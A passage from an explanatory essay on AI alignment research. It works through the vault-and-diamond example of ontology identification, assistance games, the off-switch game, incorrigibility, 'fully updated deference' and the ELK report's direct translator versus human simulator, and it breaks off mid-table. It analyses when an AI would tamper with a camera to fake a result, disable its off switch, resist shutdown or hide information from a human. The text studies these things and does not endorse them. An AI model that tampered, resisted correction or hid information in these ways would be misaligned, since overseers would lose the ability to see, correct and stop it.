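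A person could also inspect a plan before the AI carries it out, if the AI described the expected results in the person's ontology. The AI could predict those results using the person's model, but then the description would repeat the person's errors. It could instead make the prediction itself and translate it with φ, which would carry any errors in φ into the description. For example, if the AI translates (c) as "diamond here", an owner who asks about a plan to fake the picture will read that the plan keeps the diamond safe.

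### Learning the goal directly in the AI's ontology

Translation would be unnecessary if the AI learned U_AI from the start. It would assume that the person's utility function scores histories in Ω_AI, and infer this function from behaviour. According to Taylor, the value-learning methods of the time, including IRL, worked this way because they did not distinguish between the two ontologies. She found the assumption psychologically implausible. People's preferences about the things in their own ontology cause their behaviour, and most people have never heard of the things in the AI's ontology.

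The vault shows how this can go wrong. Suppose thieves have taken the diamond and left a fake picture on the camera, so the vault is in situation (c). The owner looks at the screen and does nothing. Calling the police would have cost 1 in effort and given a 50% chance of recovering the diamond. A program assumes that the owner thinks in terms of (a), (b) and (c), knows which one is the case and follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. It compares two hypotheses:

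| What the owner values | Value of calling the police | Value of doing nothing | Chance of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) at 10, (c) at 0 | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 | 0 | 2% |
| (a) and (c) both at 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 | 73% |

If the program starts with 50% on each hypothesis, then after one quiet evening it assigns 98% probability to the owner being content with a fake picture. The evening was actually quiet because the owner did not know about the theft.

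A better planner could allow for this by describing an owner who thinks in terms of (a), (b) and (c) but considers (c) impossible. Such an owner will do nothing on seeing the picture, whatever (c) is worth to them, so the program no longer draws the wrong conclusion but also can't learn the value of (c) at all.

Taylor gave a harder case, in which a person calculates something incorrectly because they know nothing about quantum physics and the AI does. The person has no beliefs about quantum states, not even false ones. The AI must conclude either that the person wanted the incorrect result or that they made a mistake. To predict such mistakes, the planner would have to describe how the person thinks the world works and how goals in that picture relate to U_AI, so it would contain the person's ontology and a translation. With a simpler planner, the AI will learn the wrong values. Taylor therefore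 did not find the direct approach promising, and this seems right, because the planner would still need to contain φ.

### Two maps that fit the same behaviour

Suppose instead that the AI has learned U_H correctly and needs a map φ. The owner has only ever been in situations (a) and (b). Every map worth considering translates (a) as "diamond here" and (b) as "diamond gone", but one translates (c) as "diamond gone" and another as "diamond here". The AI can either guard the vault, which leads to (a) with probability 0.9 and (b) with probability 0.1, or tamper with the camera, which leads to (c) for certain.

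| Plan | Expected utility if (c) means "diamond gone" | Expected utility if (c) means "diamond here" |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tamper with the camera | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability the AI assigns to the first map, the correct one. Guarding is worth 0.9 whatever p is. Tampering is worth p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p. An AI that maximises expected utility will therefore tamper when 1 − p > 0.9, or equivalently when p < 0.1.

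At that threshold, an AI that is 85% sure of the wrong map will still guard the vault, but the threshold rises as guarding becomes less likely to succeed. If guarding succeeds with probability g, the AI tampers when p is below 1 − g. If thieves succeed half the time, the AI needs to be at least 50% sure of the correct map to keep guarding, and if they succeed 95% of the time, it needs to be at least 95% sure. So an AI with a nearly hopeless task needs a very high p to stay honest, and people would most want a capable AI's help with hard tasks.

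Watching the owner for longer will not raise p. Both maps agree about (a) and (b), so everything the owner does there is equally probable under both, and by Bayes' rule p continues to reflect only the AI's initial assumptions about which maps are plausible. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* describes the same general difficulty. Suppose two settings have the same labels for all the easy cases but different correct answers for some further case. A method that must never output a wrong "yes" has to output "no" for the further case in both settings, because extrapolation cannot supply information that the labels lack.

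Taylor considered a more cautious way to handle the AI's uncertainty, minimax, which chooses the plan with the best worst-case score across the candidate utility functions. Guarding scores 0.9 at worst and tampering scores 0, so a minimax AI guards the vault even if it thinks the correct map is very unlikely. Expected utility also has the problem that its result depends on what Taylor called the "loudness" of different preferences. Multiplying a utility function by ten leaves the person's preferences the same but gives that function ten times the influence on the average. This problem doesn't arise with the two maps, because both use the same U_H, but it would if the AI were also unsure about U_H.

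Taylor thought some variant of minimax could plausibly work, but the vault example shows that it could also reject good plans. Suppose the diamond is moved to a bank next door that keeps it perfectly safe, and call this situation (d). One map translates (d) as "diamond here", because the owner still has the diamond, while another translates it as "diamond gone", because the stand is empty. The numbers for moving the diamond to the bank are then the same as those for tampering, so minimax rejects both plans. To accept the bank and reject the fake picture, the AI has to know which map is correct.

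### The pointers problem

The owner's two concepts at least refer to something real. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the independent researcher John Wentworth asked what an AI should do when a person's concepts may not refer to anything. For example, someone might value the happiness of ghosts. They want the ghosts to actually be happy, rather than just wanting to believe it. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what it would mean to satisfy this value.

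Wentworth used an ideal reasoner as a stand-in for a person, to rule out biases as the source of the difficulty. The reasoner has a causal model of the world and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. Most variables in the model are latent, such as the trees, cars and other people that the reasoner infers from the light reaching its eyes. Its utility function takes these latent variables as inputs, since people care about each other and not about patterns of light. The reasoner also calculates only the parts of the model it needs, so it can value the happiness of people it has never thought about.

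People want these latent variables to actually have good values, regardless of what they believe. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out. So the inputs to people's values can't be their own estimates. They can't be the complete physical state of the world either, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. Wentworth asked how the inputs could be the actual state of the world and also high-level objects that might not exist. To the person, a latent variable feels like a pointer to a real thing. The pointers problem is to find which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and to say what "correspond" means.

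An AI trying to help a person may make wrong predictions if it uses the person's model of the world, but a better model may lack the variables that the person's utility function needs. Steinhardt had earlier warned that values inferred by a machine are sensitive to errors in the machine's model. Wentworth thought the problem was worse, because values are also sensitive to errors in the person's model, which designers cannot choose.

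In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the host, Daniel Filan, said he would be happy to defer to an AI that had the same function from worlds to numbers as he did, and better probabilities. Wentworth replied that an AI's world model contains variables rather than a world, and that nothing guarantees the variables correspond to anything in particular. Filan said that they kind of do correspond to things in the world. Wentworth answered that this needs a separate argument, and does not follow merely from the AI being good at maximising expected utility.

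Filan's position has some merit, and *The Pointers Problem* accepts that at least some latent variables correspond to real structures. Trees are a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, so an alien with a very different world model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others. The problem looks solvable for concepts like this. The diamond is presumably one of them and the ghosts are not, but many things that people value, such as dignity or fairness, are harder to classify.

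Wentworth also showed how two obvious ways of learning values go wrong. In the first, the AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they notice pictures of mass graves, but they overlook killings that no picture shows, so the AI learns that people prefer killings to stay out of the news. In the second, the AI asks people to rank its possible actions directly. This avoids misleading pictures, but people cannot work out all the effects of an action, and their world models may predict the effects wrongly. Some actions may not fit into those models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into anyone's world model before modern science.

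Even the ideal reasoner's behaviour leaves its utility function badly underdetermined. It acts only on its estimates, and we cannot learn from its choices how it values things it cannot affect, such as the happiness of people it will never influence. Better cognitive science would not help, because this reasoner makes no cognitive mistakes. Wentworth's one major exception is AIs that purely imitate people, which have mostly different problems.

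### What makes a map correct

An AI needs some standard of correctness to choose between maps. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in the ELK report that they had no precise standard, and set out to get the clear cases right first. Even in those cases, the AI or the people training it would need a way to identify the correct map.

One natural standard is that a correct map should preserve the owner's predictions. The owner expects that when the diamond is here, a hand reaching for it will close on something hard. In (c) the hand will close on nothing, so translating (c) as "diamond here" breaks that prediction. The owner also expects the camera to show an empty stand when the diamond is gone. In (c) it shows a diamond, so translating (c) as "diamond gone" breaks a prediction too. Neither of the owner's concepts fits (c) perfectly, because the owner never thought of that situation.

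Most people would say the first prediction matters more, since being there to be picked up is part of what it means for a diamond to be in a vault, while a picture on a screen is only evidence that the diamond is there. But an AI comparing two models would need a way to know this. If it counted how often the owner relied on each prediction, it would probably get the wrong answer, because the owner looks at the screen every evening and hardly ever reaches for the diamond.

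Another standard is what the owner would say after learning everything relevant. An owner who heard about the theft and the fake picture would say that the diamond was gone. This seems closer to what people mean by a correct translation. It works well for (c), which is easy to explain, but less well for situations that need long explanations, because the explanation has to use concepts the owner understands, and choosing those concepts already requires a translation. The owner's concepts may also change as they learn. Taylor noted that a utility function over the human's ontology can't express a person's truly final goals. To reach those, people would have to clarify their concepts and form preferences about the new ones, which is a philosophical process.

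Taylor gave another example in which the right translation matters a great deal. People want to keep control of their own lives, so a state in the human's ontology might record how much autonomy the person has. A good map would take any history in which the AI manipulates someone and translate it into one where that person has little autonomy. A successfully manipulated person may feel entirely free, so this case has the same structure as (c), with the person's own feelings in place of the camera. Taylor thought autonomy was complex and would be hard to learn. Christiano agreed that it was complex, and doubted that it had a simple or natural definition in any reasonable ontology. He thought a system would respect autonomy only by predicting human behaviour well, for instance by predicting that people would turn down actions that greatly reduced their autonomy.

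The ghost example suggests that no single standard will work for everyone. On learning that there are no ghosts, one person might stop caring, while another might decide that they had really cared about the wishes of the dead and keep respecting those. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that researchers should not impose a general rule for matching models, because the right way to handle such cases depends on what the person wants. This is reasonable, but it makes the problem circular, because the AI needs φ to act on the person's preferences and would need some of those preferences to choose φ.

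### Whether translation belongs to the human model

All this treats translation as a separate step after goal inference. After the ELK report came out, the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner asked others how their research plans dealt with ontology identification. He expected some to hope that a better model of human irrationality would let an AI recover people's true preferences from their flawed feedback. He argued that these preferences would still be the wrong type of object for the AI to use, because they would be about things in the human's ontology.

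A commenter objected that the human model could include the translation. Write d for the planner, so that the person's policy is π = d(U_H). Now define a new planner d′ that accepts utility functions over the AI's ontology:

d′(U_AI) = d(U_AI ∘ φ⁻¹) = d(U_H) = π

Here φ⁻¹ is the inverse of φ, mapping the human's ontology to the AI's, and U_AI ∘ φ⁻¹ means applying φ⁻¹ first and then U_AI. The new planner converts the AI's utility function into the human's ontology and then plans as the person does. The pair (d′, U_AI) explains the person's behaviour exactly as well as the pair (d, U_H), and the AI can maximise U_AI directly. On this account, the owner in situation (c) has a goal about the real world and a planner biased towards approving of whatever puts a diamond on the screen. The commenter considered this description as valid as saying that the owner does not understand what the AI knows.

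The algebra is correct, with one small complication. In the vault, the correct map translates both (b) and (c) as "diamond gone", so running it backwards from "diamond gone" gives two answers. This does no harm, because U_AI is 0 for both. But the same algebra also works for the wrong map:

| Translation of (c) | U_AI for (a), (b), (c) | What the new planner does in (c) | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
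| "Diamond gone" | 1, 0, 0 | Mistakes (c) for (a) | The owner's actual policy |
| "Diamond here" | 1, 0, 1 | Makes no mistake | The owner's actual policy |

This is the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong described, with the translation map now inside the planner. A researcher who adopts the commenter's definition still has to choose between the two rows, both of which fit the owner's behaviour. The choice is now about d′ instead of φ, but it requires the same missing information.

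The commenter did not claim otherwise, and had called the sense in which better models of irrationality suffice "trivial". Someone else compared this sense to explaining people by saying that whatever they do is what they want, and asked whether some argument about types could rule out such useless explanations. The commenter doubted it, because the sets of possible planners and rewards are far too unconstrained. The commenter thought researchers would probably have to use AI to do the cognitive science and express human biases in terms of the AI's world model. If so, whether translation counts as part of the human model makes little practical difference.

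Jenner thought that treating translation separately did make a difference. He had once believed that an extremely good model of irrationality, though hard to build, would at least solve the problem of specifying a goal, but the separation showed him that it would not. It also suggested that researchers who solve translation can probably use the solution directly to get the AI to report what it knows, and skip modelling irrationality. In the vault example, an AI with the correct φ could tell the owner that the diamond is gone, and the owner could decide what to do without anyone needing a theory of why the owner sometimes forgets to lock up.

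This is the best practical reason for separating the two problems, but it assumes that people can make good enough decisions once they have the facts. That is more plausible when they are judging whether a diamond was stolen than when they are judging a plan to redesign a city. The commenter was also inclined to think that getting AIs to report what they know was more tractable than learning preferences through cognitive science.

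The commenter also worried that ontology identification might be a real problem and still not be worth thinking about. No-free-lunch theorems prove that no learning method is better than the others on average over all possible problems, yet machine learning works because real problems have structure. Jenner agreed that training might likewise produce the correct translation by default. But he didn't think researchers had seen evidence about translation comparable to the many cases of good generalisation they had seen in machine learning.

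In the comments on Taylor's 2015 post, Christiano had questioned separating ontology identification from the easy goal inference problem. He wanted to see a credible strategy for easy goal inference. He couldn't see how anyone would solve that problem without incidentally dealing with ontology identification, or how solving ontology identification would help with it. Taylor took his intuition to be that any method that correctly models human mistakes when the person and the AI share an ontology will also handle the mistakes that arise when they do not. She mostly agreed, but worked on ontology identification anyway because easier versions of it seemed useful for AIs with concrete physical tasks and because she did not see many promising ways to work on goal inference directly.

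Whether Christiano was right depends on what counts as solving goal inference. His problem is to find any reasonable representation of what a person wants. If that representation can be in the person's own concepts, an AI could solve the problem completely and still not know what to do about (c). If the AI must be able to apply the representation to its own predictions, a solution must include a translation and would therefore also settle ontology identification. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, uses the first reading. It lists identifying values from behaviour and the mismatch between ontologies as separate problems, because an AI with a precise account of human values would not automatically know how to optimise them.

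Christiano drew a different practical conclusion from Jenner's. He doubted that goal inference was well defined, so he wanted researchers to avoid any approach that depends on it. The alternatives he knew of expressed everything in terms of human behaviour, and would therefore avoid ontology identification too. By 2021, in the ELK report, he was working on translation after all, but in a form that does not require goal inference because it leaves people to decide what they want.

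## Assistance games and the assumption of a shared description of the world

So far the AI in the vault has only watched the owner. It could also ask questions, and the owner could deliberately show it what they care about. An assistance game describes this kind of cooperation. The game can also give the AI a reason to let the owner stop it, which would be valuable if the AI had the wrong translation map.

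### How the game works

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines an assistance game by the following parts:

| Part | Meaning | Example in the vault |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Diamond here, diamond gone |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the human and the machine | Locking up, guarding, asking |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Thieves empty an open vault on 30% of nights |
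| Θ | The possible values of θ, the numbers that define the human's reward | How much the owner values the diamond |
| R | The shared reward, given the state, both actions and θ | 10 for the diamond, −1 for locking |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ | 50% that the owner cares about the diamond |
| γ | The discount on later rewards, between 0 and 1 | 1 if only one evening matters |

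The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human learns θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward.

In ordinary IRL, the machine assumes that the human acts as though no machine were there. That assumption rules out a lot of useful teaching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches a watching robot very little. They could instead explain the steps and point out the spare supplies, and the robot could ask what a button does. In an assistance game, the human teaches and the machine asks whenever this raises the shared reward, so nobody has to program either behaviour separately.

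For example, suppose a human makes two office supplies, after which the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples, so two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But the machine will respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). A human who ignored the machine would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

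A robot can also learn less accurately when it is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared a "literal" robot, which assumes that people simply pursue their reward, with a "pedagogic" robot, which assumes that they are teaching. They proved that a pedagogic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. They also tested both robots on data from 60 people who had moved around grids of safe and dangerous tiles. The literal robot did better even with the people who were trying to teach. Letting the pedagogic robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference.

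### Why an uncertain AI might defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three choices. It can carry out a plan, propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which earns 0. Suppose the AI in the vault is considering a plan to replace the door. It estimates a 60% chance that the new door is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

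| The AI's choice | Owner always decides correctly | Owner is wrong 20% of the time | Owner is wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the door | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Propose it and wait | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the owner always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner stops the AI exactly when the door would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the plan could either help or harm.

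With less reliable people, the result depends on how confident the AI is. In the door example, the AI waits as long as the owner is wrong less than 40% of the time, which is the AI's own chance of being wrong. If the AI were 95% sure that the door was a good idea, it would wait only for an owner who is wrong less than 5% of the time. Not waiting for an unreliable person is sometimes reasonable. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can't make the AI as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no idea which plan to propose. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, only an uncertain robot will leave its off switch alone.

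The calculation assumes that the owner's decision carries information about whether the plan is good. This assumption fails for a plan that ends in (c), where the diamond is gone and the camera shows a fake picture. An owner who judges the plan by its predicted video will see a diamond and approve. An AI with the correct translation map will expect this mistake and look for a better plan, but an AI with the wrong map will propose the plan, wait for a decision and get permission.

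### What both players know in advance

The machine starts out uncertain about θ, but it knows the set of states and the formula that turns θ into a reward. Often the formula is a weighted sum of features:

R(s; θ) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Each f is a measurable property of the state, and each θ is the weight the human gives it. In the main experiment in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot learned from a simulated human which parts of a map were valuable. The features measured closeness to certain points, and both players knew where the points were, so the robot only had to learn how much each feature mattered. With either 3 or 10 features, the robot later collected more reward when the simulated human had chosen its route to teach the robot than when the simulated human had only pursued its own reward.

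In the vault example, someone has to choose the states before the game can begin. If they choose the owner's two states, "diamond here" and "diamond gone", they must give the AI a rule for assigning (c) to one of them. If they choose the AI's three states, they must assume that the owner can tell (a) from (c) and has a settled value for each. The real owner cannot tell them apart and may never have thought about (c).

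A more realistic game would let the owner's reward apply to the owner's concepts and make the translation map φ, from the AI's histories to the owner's, unknown as well. In the notation of Taylor's formalism, the reward for a history ω in the AI's ontology would be

R(ω; θ, φ) = E[U_H(φ(ω); θ)]

and the AI would have to learn both θ and φ. This changes the game in an important way. In the standard version, the human knows whatever is hidden from the machine and can choose actions that reveal it. Here neither player knows φ. The owner can show how much the diamond matters by locking up on a cold night, but can't set out to teach the AI about (c) without knowing that (c) is possible. The AI has to put the case to the owner.

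### What questions and inspections reveal

Suppose the owner sees the vault only through the camera, and the AI is considering two hypotheses. On the "diamond" hypothesis, the owner values (a) at 10 and (c) at 0. On the "picture" hypothesis, the owner values both at 10. The hypotheses could differ in θ or in φ, and the calculation is the same either way. After each answer from the owner, Bayes' rule gives

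new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the answer on the diamond hypothesis divided by its probability on the picture hypothesis.

The vault is in (c), and the AI asks whether everything is all right. The owner looks at the screen, sees a diamond and says yes. If this answer is 95% likely under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The same is true of every question the owner answers by looking at the screen, so asking more of them does not help.

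Suppose the AI opens the vault and takes the owner to the empty stand. The owner will object with probability 95% under the diamond hypothesis and, say, 5% under the picture hypothesis, so an objection favors the diamond hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of 19. If the AI started at 50%, one objection raises its probability for the diamond hypothesis to 95%, and a second raises it to 99.7%.

The AI also has a reason to arrange this visit. In the earlier choice of plans, guarding the vault was worth 0.9, and tampering with the camera was worth 1 if the owner would accept the picture and 0 otherwise. An AI that is 50% sure of each hypothesis will guard the vault, for an expected value of 0.9. If it could find out which hypothesis was true before choosing, its expected value would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. It will therefore arrange an inspection if doing so reduces the expected value by less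 than 0.05. This is an advantage over IRL, in which the AI only watches what the owner happens to do.

However, an inspection only helps with differences that the owner can detect. If thieves leave a glass copy that looks and feels like the diamond, a visit to the stand has a likelihood ratio of 1 again. The owner could bring a jeweller, but a better copy might fool the jeweller too. As with extra cameras, a capable enough AI may get round each new test. Some outcomes, such as the effects of a fifty-year plan, also come too late for anyone to inspect.

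The AI could describe such outcomes instead of showing them. If asked, "Would you be happy with a fake picture?", the owner will say no, which separates the two hypotheses without anyone visiting the vault. This works because the question is easy to put in the owner's words. If the owner has no words for an outcome, the AI needs at least part of φ before it can ask about it.

### When the AI's prior is wrong

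Inspection also requires the AI to give the correct hypothesis some probability from the start. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied cases where it does not. In their model, a robot uses a human's orders to estimate θ, then decides whether to obey. If the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying. A robot whose model lacks a feature that the human cares about disobeys too often. If the model instead has extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it needs to but still does better than a robot that always obeys. They therefore recommended giving robots more complex models, so that they err towards obedience.

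The vault example shows why a missing feature is dangerous. Suppose the AI's reward formula has one feature for a diamond on the screen and another for effort, which the AI assumes lowers the reward. The owner orders it to open the vault and check. Opening the vault takes effort and doesn't change the picture on the screen, so no value of θ makes this the best order. The AI will conclude that the owner has made a mistake and will not obey. A feature for what is actually on the stand would fix this, but a designer would have to think of it and find it in the AI's model.

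*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small programming error can remove an AI's incentive to defer altogether. In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the AI calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, so it always prefers that action. In half of those cases θ is 1 and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff over all games. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human should expect a loss whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty AI calculates that ignoring it is better for the human.

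If the programmers force the AI to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But an AI that can avoid the situation in which the switch works will do so. Carey also tried rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward made it shut down even when it was working properly, and a reward that exactly compensated the AI for shutting down failed as soon as avoiding the switch brought a small benefit.

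Carey's last example is closer to ontology identification. By his account, Milli and colleagues had proposed that an AI should follow orders for a while and check whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it should defer to the human from then on. Carey imagined an AI that treats two actions, one good and one bad, as a single action, and always performs the bad one when it tries to perform that action. The human keeps choosing the good action, which the AI records as its single action every time. The AI therefore finds that its predictions are perfect and goes on to perform the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the AI will never shut down.

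This is the same error as treating (a) and (c) as one situation, except that it concerns actions. It would be easy to make in practice, because IRL algorithms typically start from a record of human actions and don't include a way to extract one from raw data such as video. Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module that programmers could verify, and that would still work if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions were all wrong. He thought such a system could probably be described as an assistance game, but he did not have a design for one.

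### Fully updated deference

A different objection applies even to an AI that starts out deferring for the right reasons. A MIRI article called *updated deference* considers an AI that would let people shut it down because it expects them to do better than its own best guess about their goals. The article points out that this AI may do better still by staying on, learning the goal by observing people, and then pursuing it.

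In the door example, suppose the AI can disable its off switch and then find out for itself whether the door is worth 10 or −10. Doing so is worth 6, the same as waiting for an owner who never makes a mistake and more than waiting for one who is wrong 20% of the time. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal. They acknowledged in their conclusion that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide.

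If the AI learns the right goal, this does no harm. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives an example of what happens if it doesn't. An AI is certain that people want the universe full of paperclips but unsure which colour they prefer. It asks, learns that the answer is red, and no longer has any reason to listen to anyone. Because it can foresee this, it will resist shutdown from the start.

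Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn anything more from people. *updated deference* argues that this would undermine the reason for deferring. The AI lets people take over because it believes their actions reflect the true goal, which means it can also learn the goal from those actions. If their actions carried no information about the goal, the AI would gain nothing by leaving them in charge. An AI that can never resolve its uncertainty will maximise the average of the remaining candidate goals, which is the same as having a fixed goal.

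Russell replied that the paperclip AI could exist only if somebody gave it a prior that assigned zero probability to every other human goal. With a broad prior, the AI would move gradually towards the true goal, and until then it would act cautiously and ask permission. He added that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself a plan, which the AI would submit for approval unless the plan was certain to be harmless. He also argued that if the prior excluded the true goal but included one almost as good, and maximising that goal gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI.

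Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected that, under any learning rule people now know how to state, the average of the remaining candidates would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He also connected the dispute to ontology identification, because programmers do not know how to direct an AI at the actual paperclips shown in a webcam image.

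The essay concludes that the two sides disagree about whether an AI could form a wrong model of human goals that nothing can correct. The vault example suggests that it could, even if its prior excludes nothing. Suppose the AI gives the diamond hypothesis 5% and the picture hypothesis 95%, and the owner only ever looks at the screen. After years of observation, the AI will still give the diamond hypothesis 5%. It will then assign an expected value of 0.95 to tampering and 0.9 to guarding, so it will tamper. Its goal may also agree with the owner's in 99.9% of the situations that have come up so far. This agreement is much weaker than Russell's 99.9%, because the AI can steer towards the remaining 0.1%.

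Russell's argument is stronger where people can check. At a probability of 5%, the AI would still accept a loss of up to 0.045 to get an inspection. If the owner discovered the fake and protested, the likelihood ratio of 19 would raise the AI's probability from 5% to 50%, enough for it to go back to guarding the vault. The off switch therefore gives some protection against a wrong map, but only when the owner finds out what has happened.

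### Games in which people see only part of the world

In the original assistance game, both players see the whole state, so the owner would know about the fake picture. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied games in which each player has separate and incomplete observations, to find out whether an AI that shares the human's reward would ever have a reason to limit what the human sees.

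In some cases the AI has a reason to do the opposite. In one of their examples, an AI tries to install software on a remote machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment that earns 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the human's best choice is not to run the experiment, which earns 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation, which earns 0.5 on average. The AI therefore turns logging on. Earlier work had found that training an AI on human ratings can instead encourage it to hide error messages.

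But Emmons and colleagues also found three reasons for an AI to interfere with observations, which means giving the human a less informative view when a more informative one was available with otherwise identical effects. One reason is to communicate something only the AI knows. If a human is choosing among ten versions of a program and only the AI knows which are compatible, the AI can hide the incompatible ones. A human who knows that the AI does this learns more from the short list than from the full one. More generally, there is always an optimal solution without interference if we judge the AI's whole policy rather than its individual actions.

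The AI may also interfere to find out what the human prefers, for instance by making two similar computers look different and seeing which one the human picks. It may also interfere to prevent mistakes. Suppose a human has to choose between two options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The AI can show a long document that gives the exact values or a short one that says only which option is better. If the human follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the long document leads to an average reward of about 3.86 and the short one to about 3.93, because the human chooses less reliably when they know little is at stake.

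In an experiment with a simple shopping game, the AI could hide products from a human who had information about them that the AI lacked. Hiding products conveyed some of the AI's own information to the human but left some of the human's information unused. The AI's incentive to hide products grew with the amount of private information it had.

These games resemble the vault more closely, but they still give both players the same set of states. The reward depends on the true state, so once the designer has scored (c) at 0, the AI gains nothing by faking the picture. A human who knows the rules of the game and the AI's policy can also form accurate beliefs about the hidden state. In the vault, the owner would see a diamond on the screen and correctly work out the probability that the picture is fake. But partial observability describes things that people can't see, and an owner who has never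 thought of (c) doesn't have it in their world model, so they can't give it any probability.

Other results also rely on the two sides sharing a description. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI in an assistance game will respond correctly to shutdown requests if four conditions hold, including that the AI knows what the human observes. The AI in the vault knows exactly what the camera shows, so it can meet that condition and still have the wrong map. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) includes the states and the possible goals in the definition of the game and gives both players the same prior.

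*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the human sees a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only the human's actions. It gives the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for such games. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would earn, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This is useful when the human knows more than the machine, but in the vault the AI knows more, and the owner's actions in (c) carry no information about the theft because the owner does not know about it.

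The AI could tell the owner that the diamond is gone. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the AI can send unlimited messages at no cost, at least one optimal solution involves no interference. They warned that this works only if the human can reliably understand and act on the messages, and they expected that in practice people and AIs would sometimes fail to understand each other. In the vault, the message is easy to understand, but an AI whose map translates (c) as "diamond here" will not send it.

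## Training a translator on human answers

Researchers could try to train the translation map from examples, as they train most neural networks. On most evenings the owner knows whether the diamond is in the vault and can supply the correct answer. Researchers can then train the map to reproduce those answers. The ELK report by Christiano and colleagues centers on this idea and the ways it could fail.

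Christiano and colleagues start with a predictor, a model that receives the first part of a video from the vault and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. They attach a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" During training, a weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow what happens and will notice any tampering. The reporter scores better the more closely its answers match people's. They thought it plausible, at first sight, that such a reporter would also answer correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that people can't follow. The predictor's internal state already represents what is happening, and translating it into words may be the most natural way to answer.

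### Two reporters that give the same answers

To see what else training might produce, they assumed that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. The net specifies the probability of each value of a node, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means fixing the values of the observed nodes and working out the probabilities of the rest.

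Suppose the owner's net has a node for the diamond and a node for the picture. The owner thinks that thieves have a 30% chance of taking the diamond tonight, and that if they do, there is a 1% chance of the camera showing a diamond by mistake. When the owner sees a diamond on the screen, inference gives

P(diamond here) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01) ≈ 99.6%

The predictor's net has many more nodes, including one for a fake picture in front of the camera. If the planned actions let thieves take the diamond and then put up a fake, the predictor's net gives "diamond here" a probability of about zero, but still correctly predicts that the screen will show a diamond.

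A direct translator computes each of the owner's nodes from the predictor's nodes. For example, the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator would look for the diamond among these points and check whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It then runs the owner's inference on them and answers "99.6% likely to be here".

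| What happens | The owner's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
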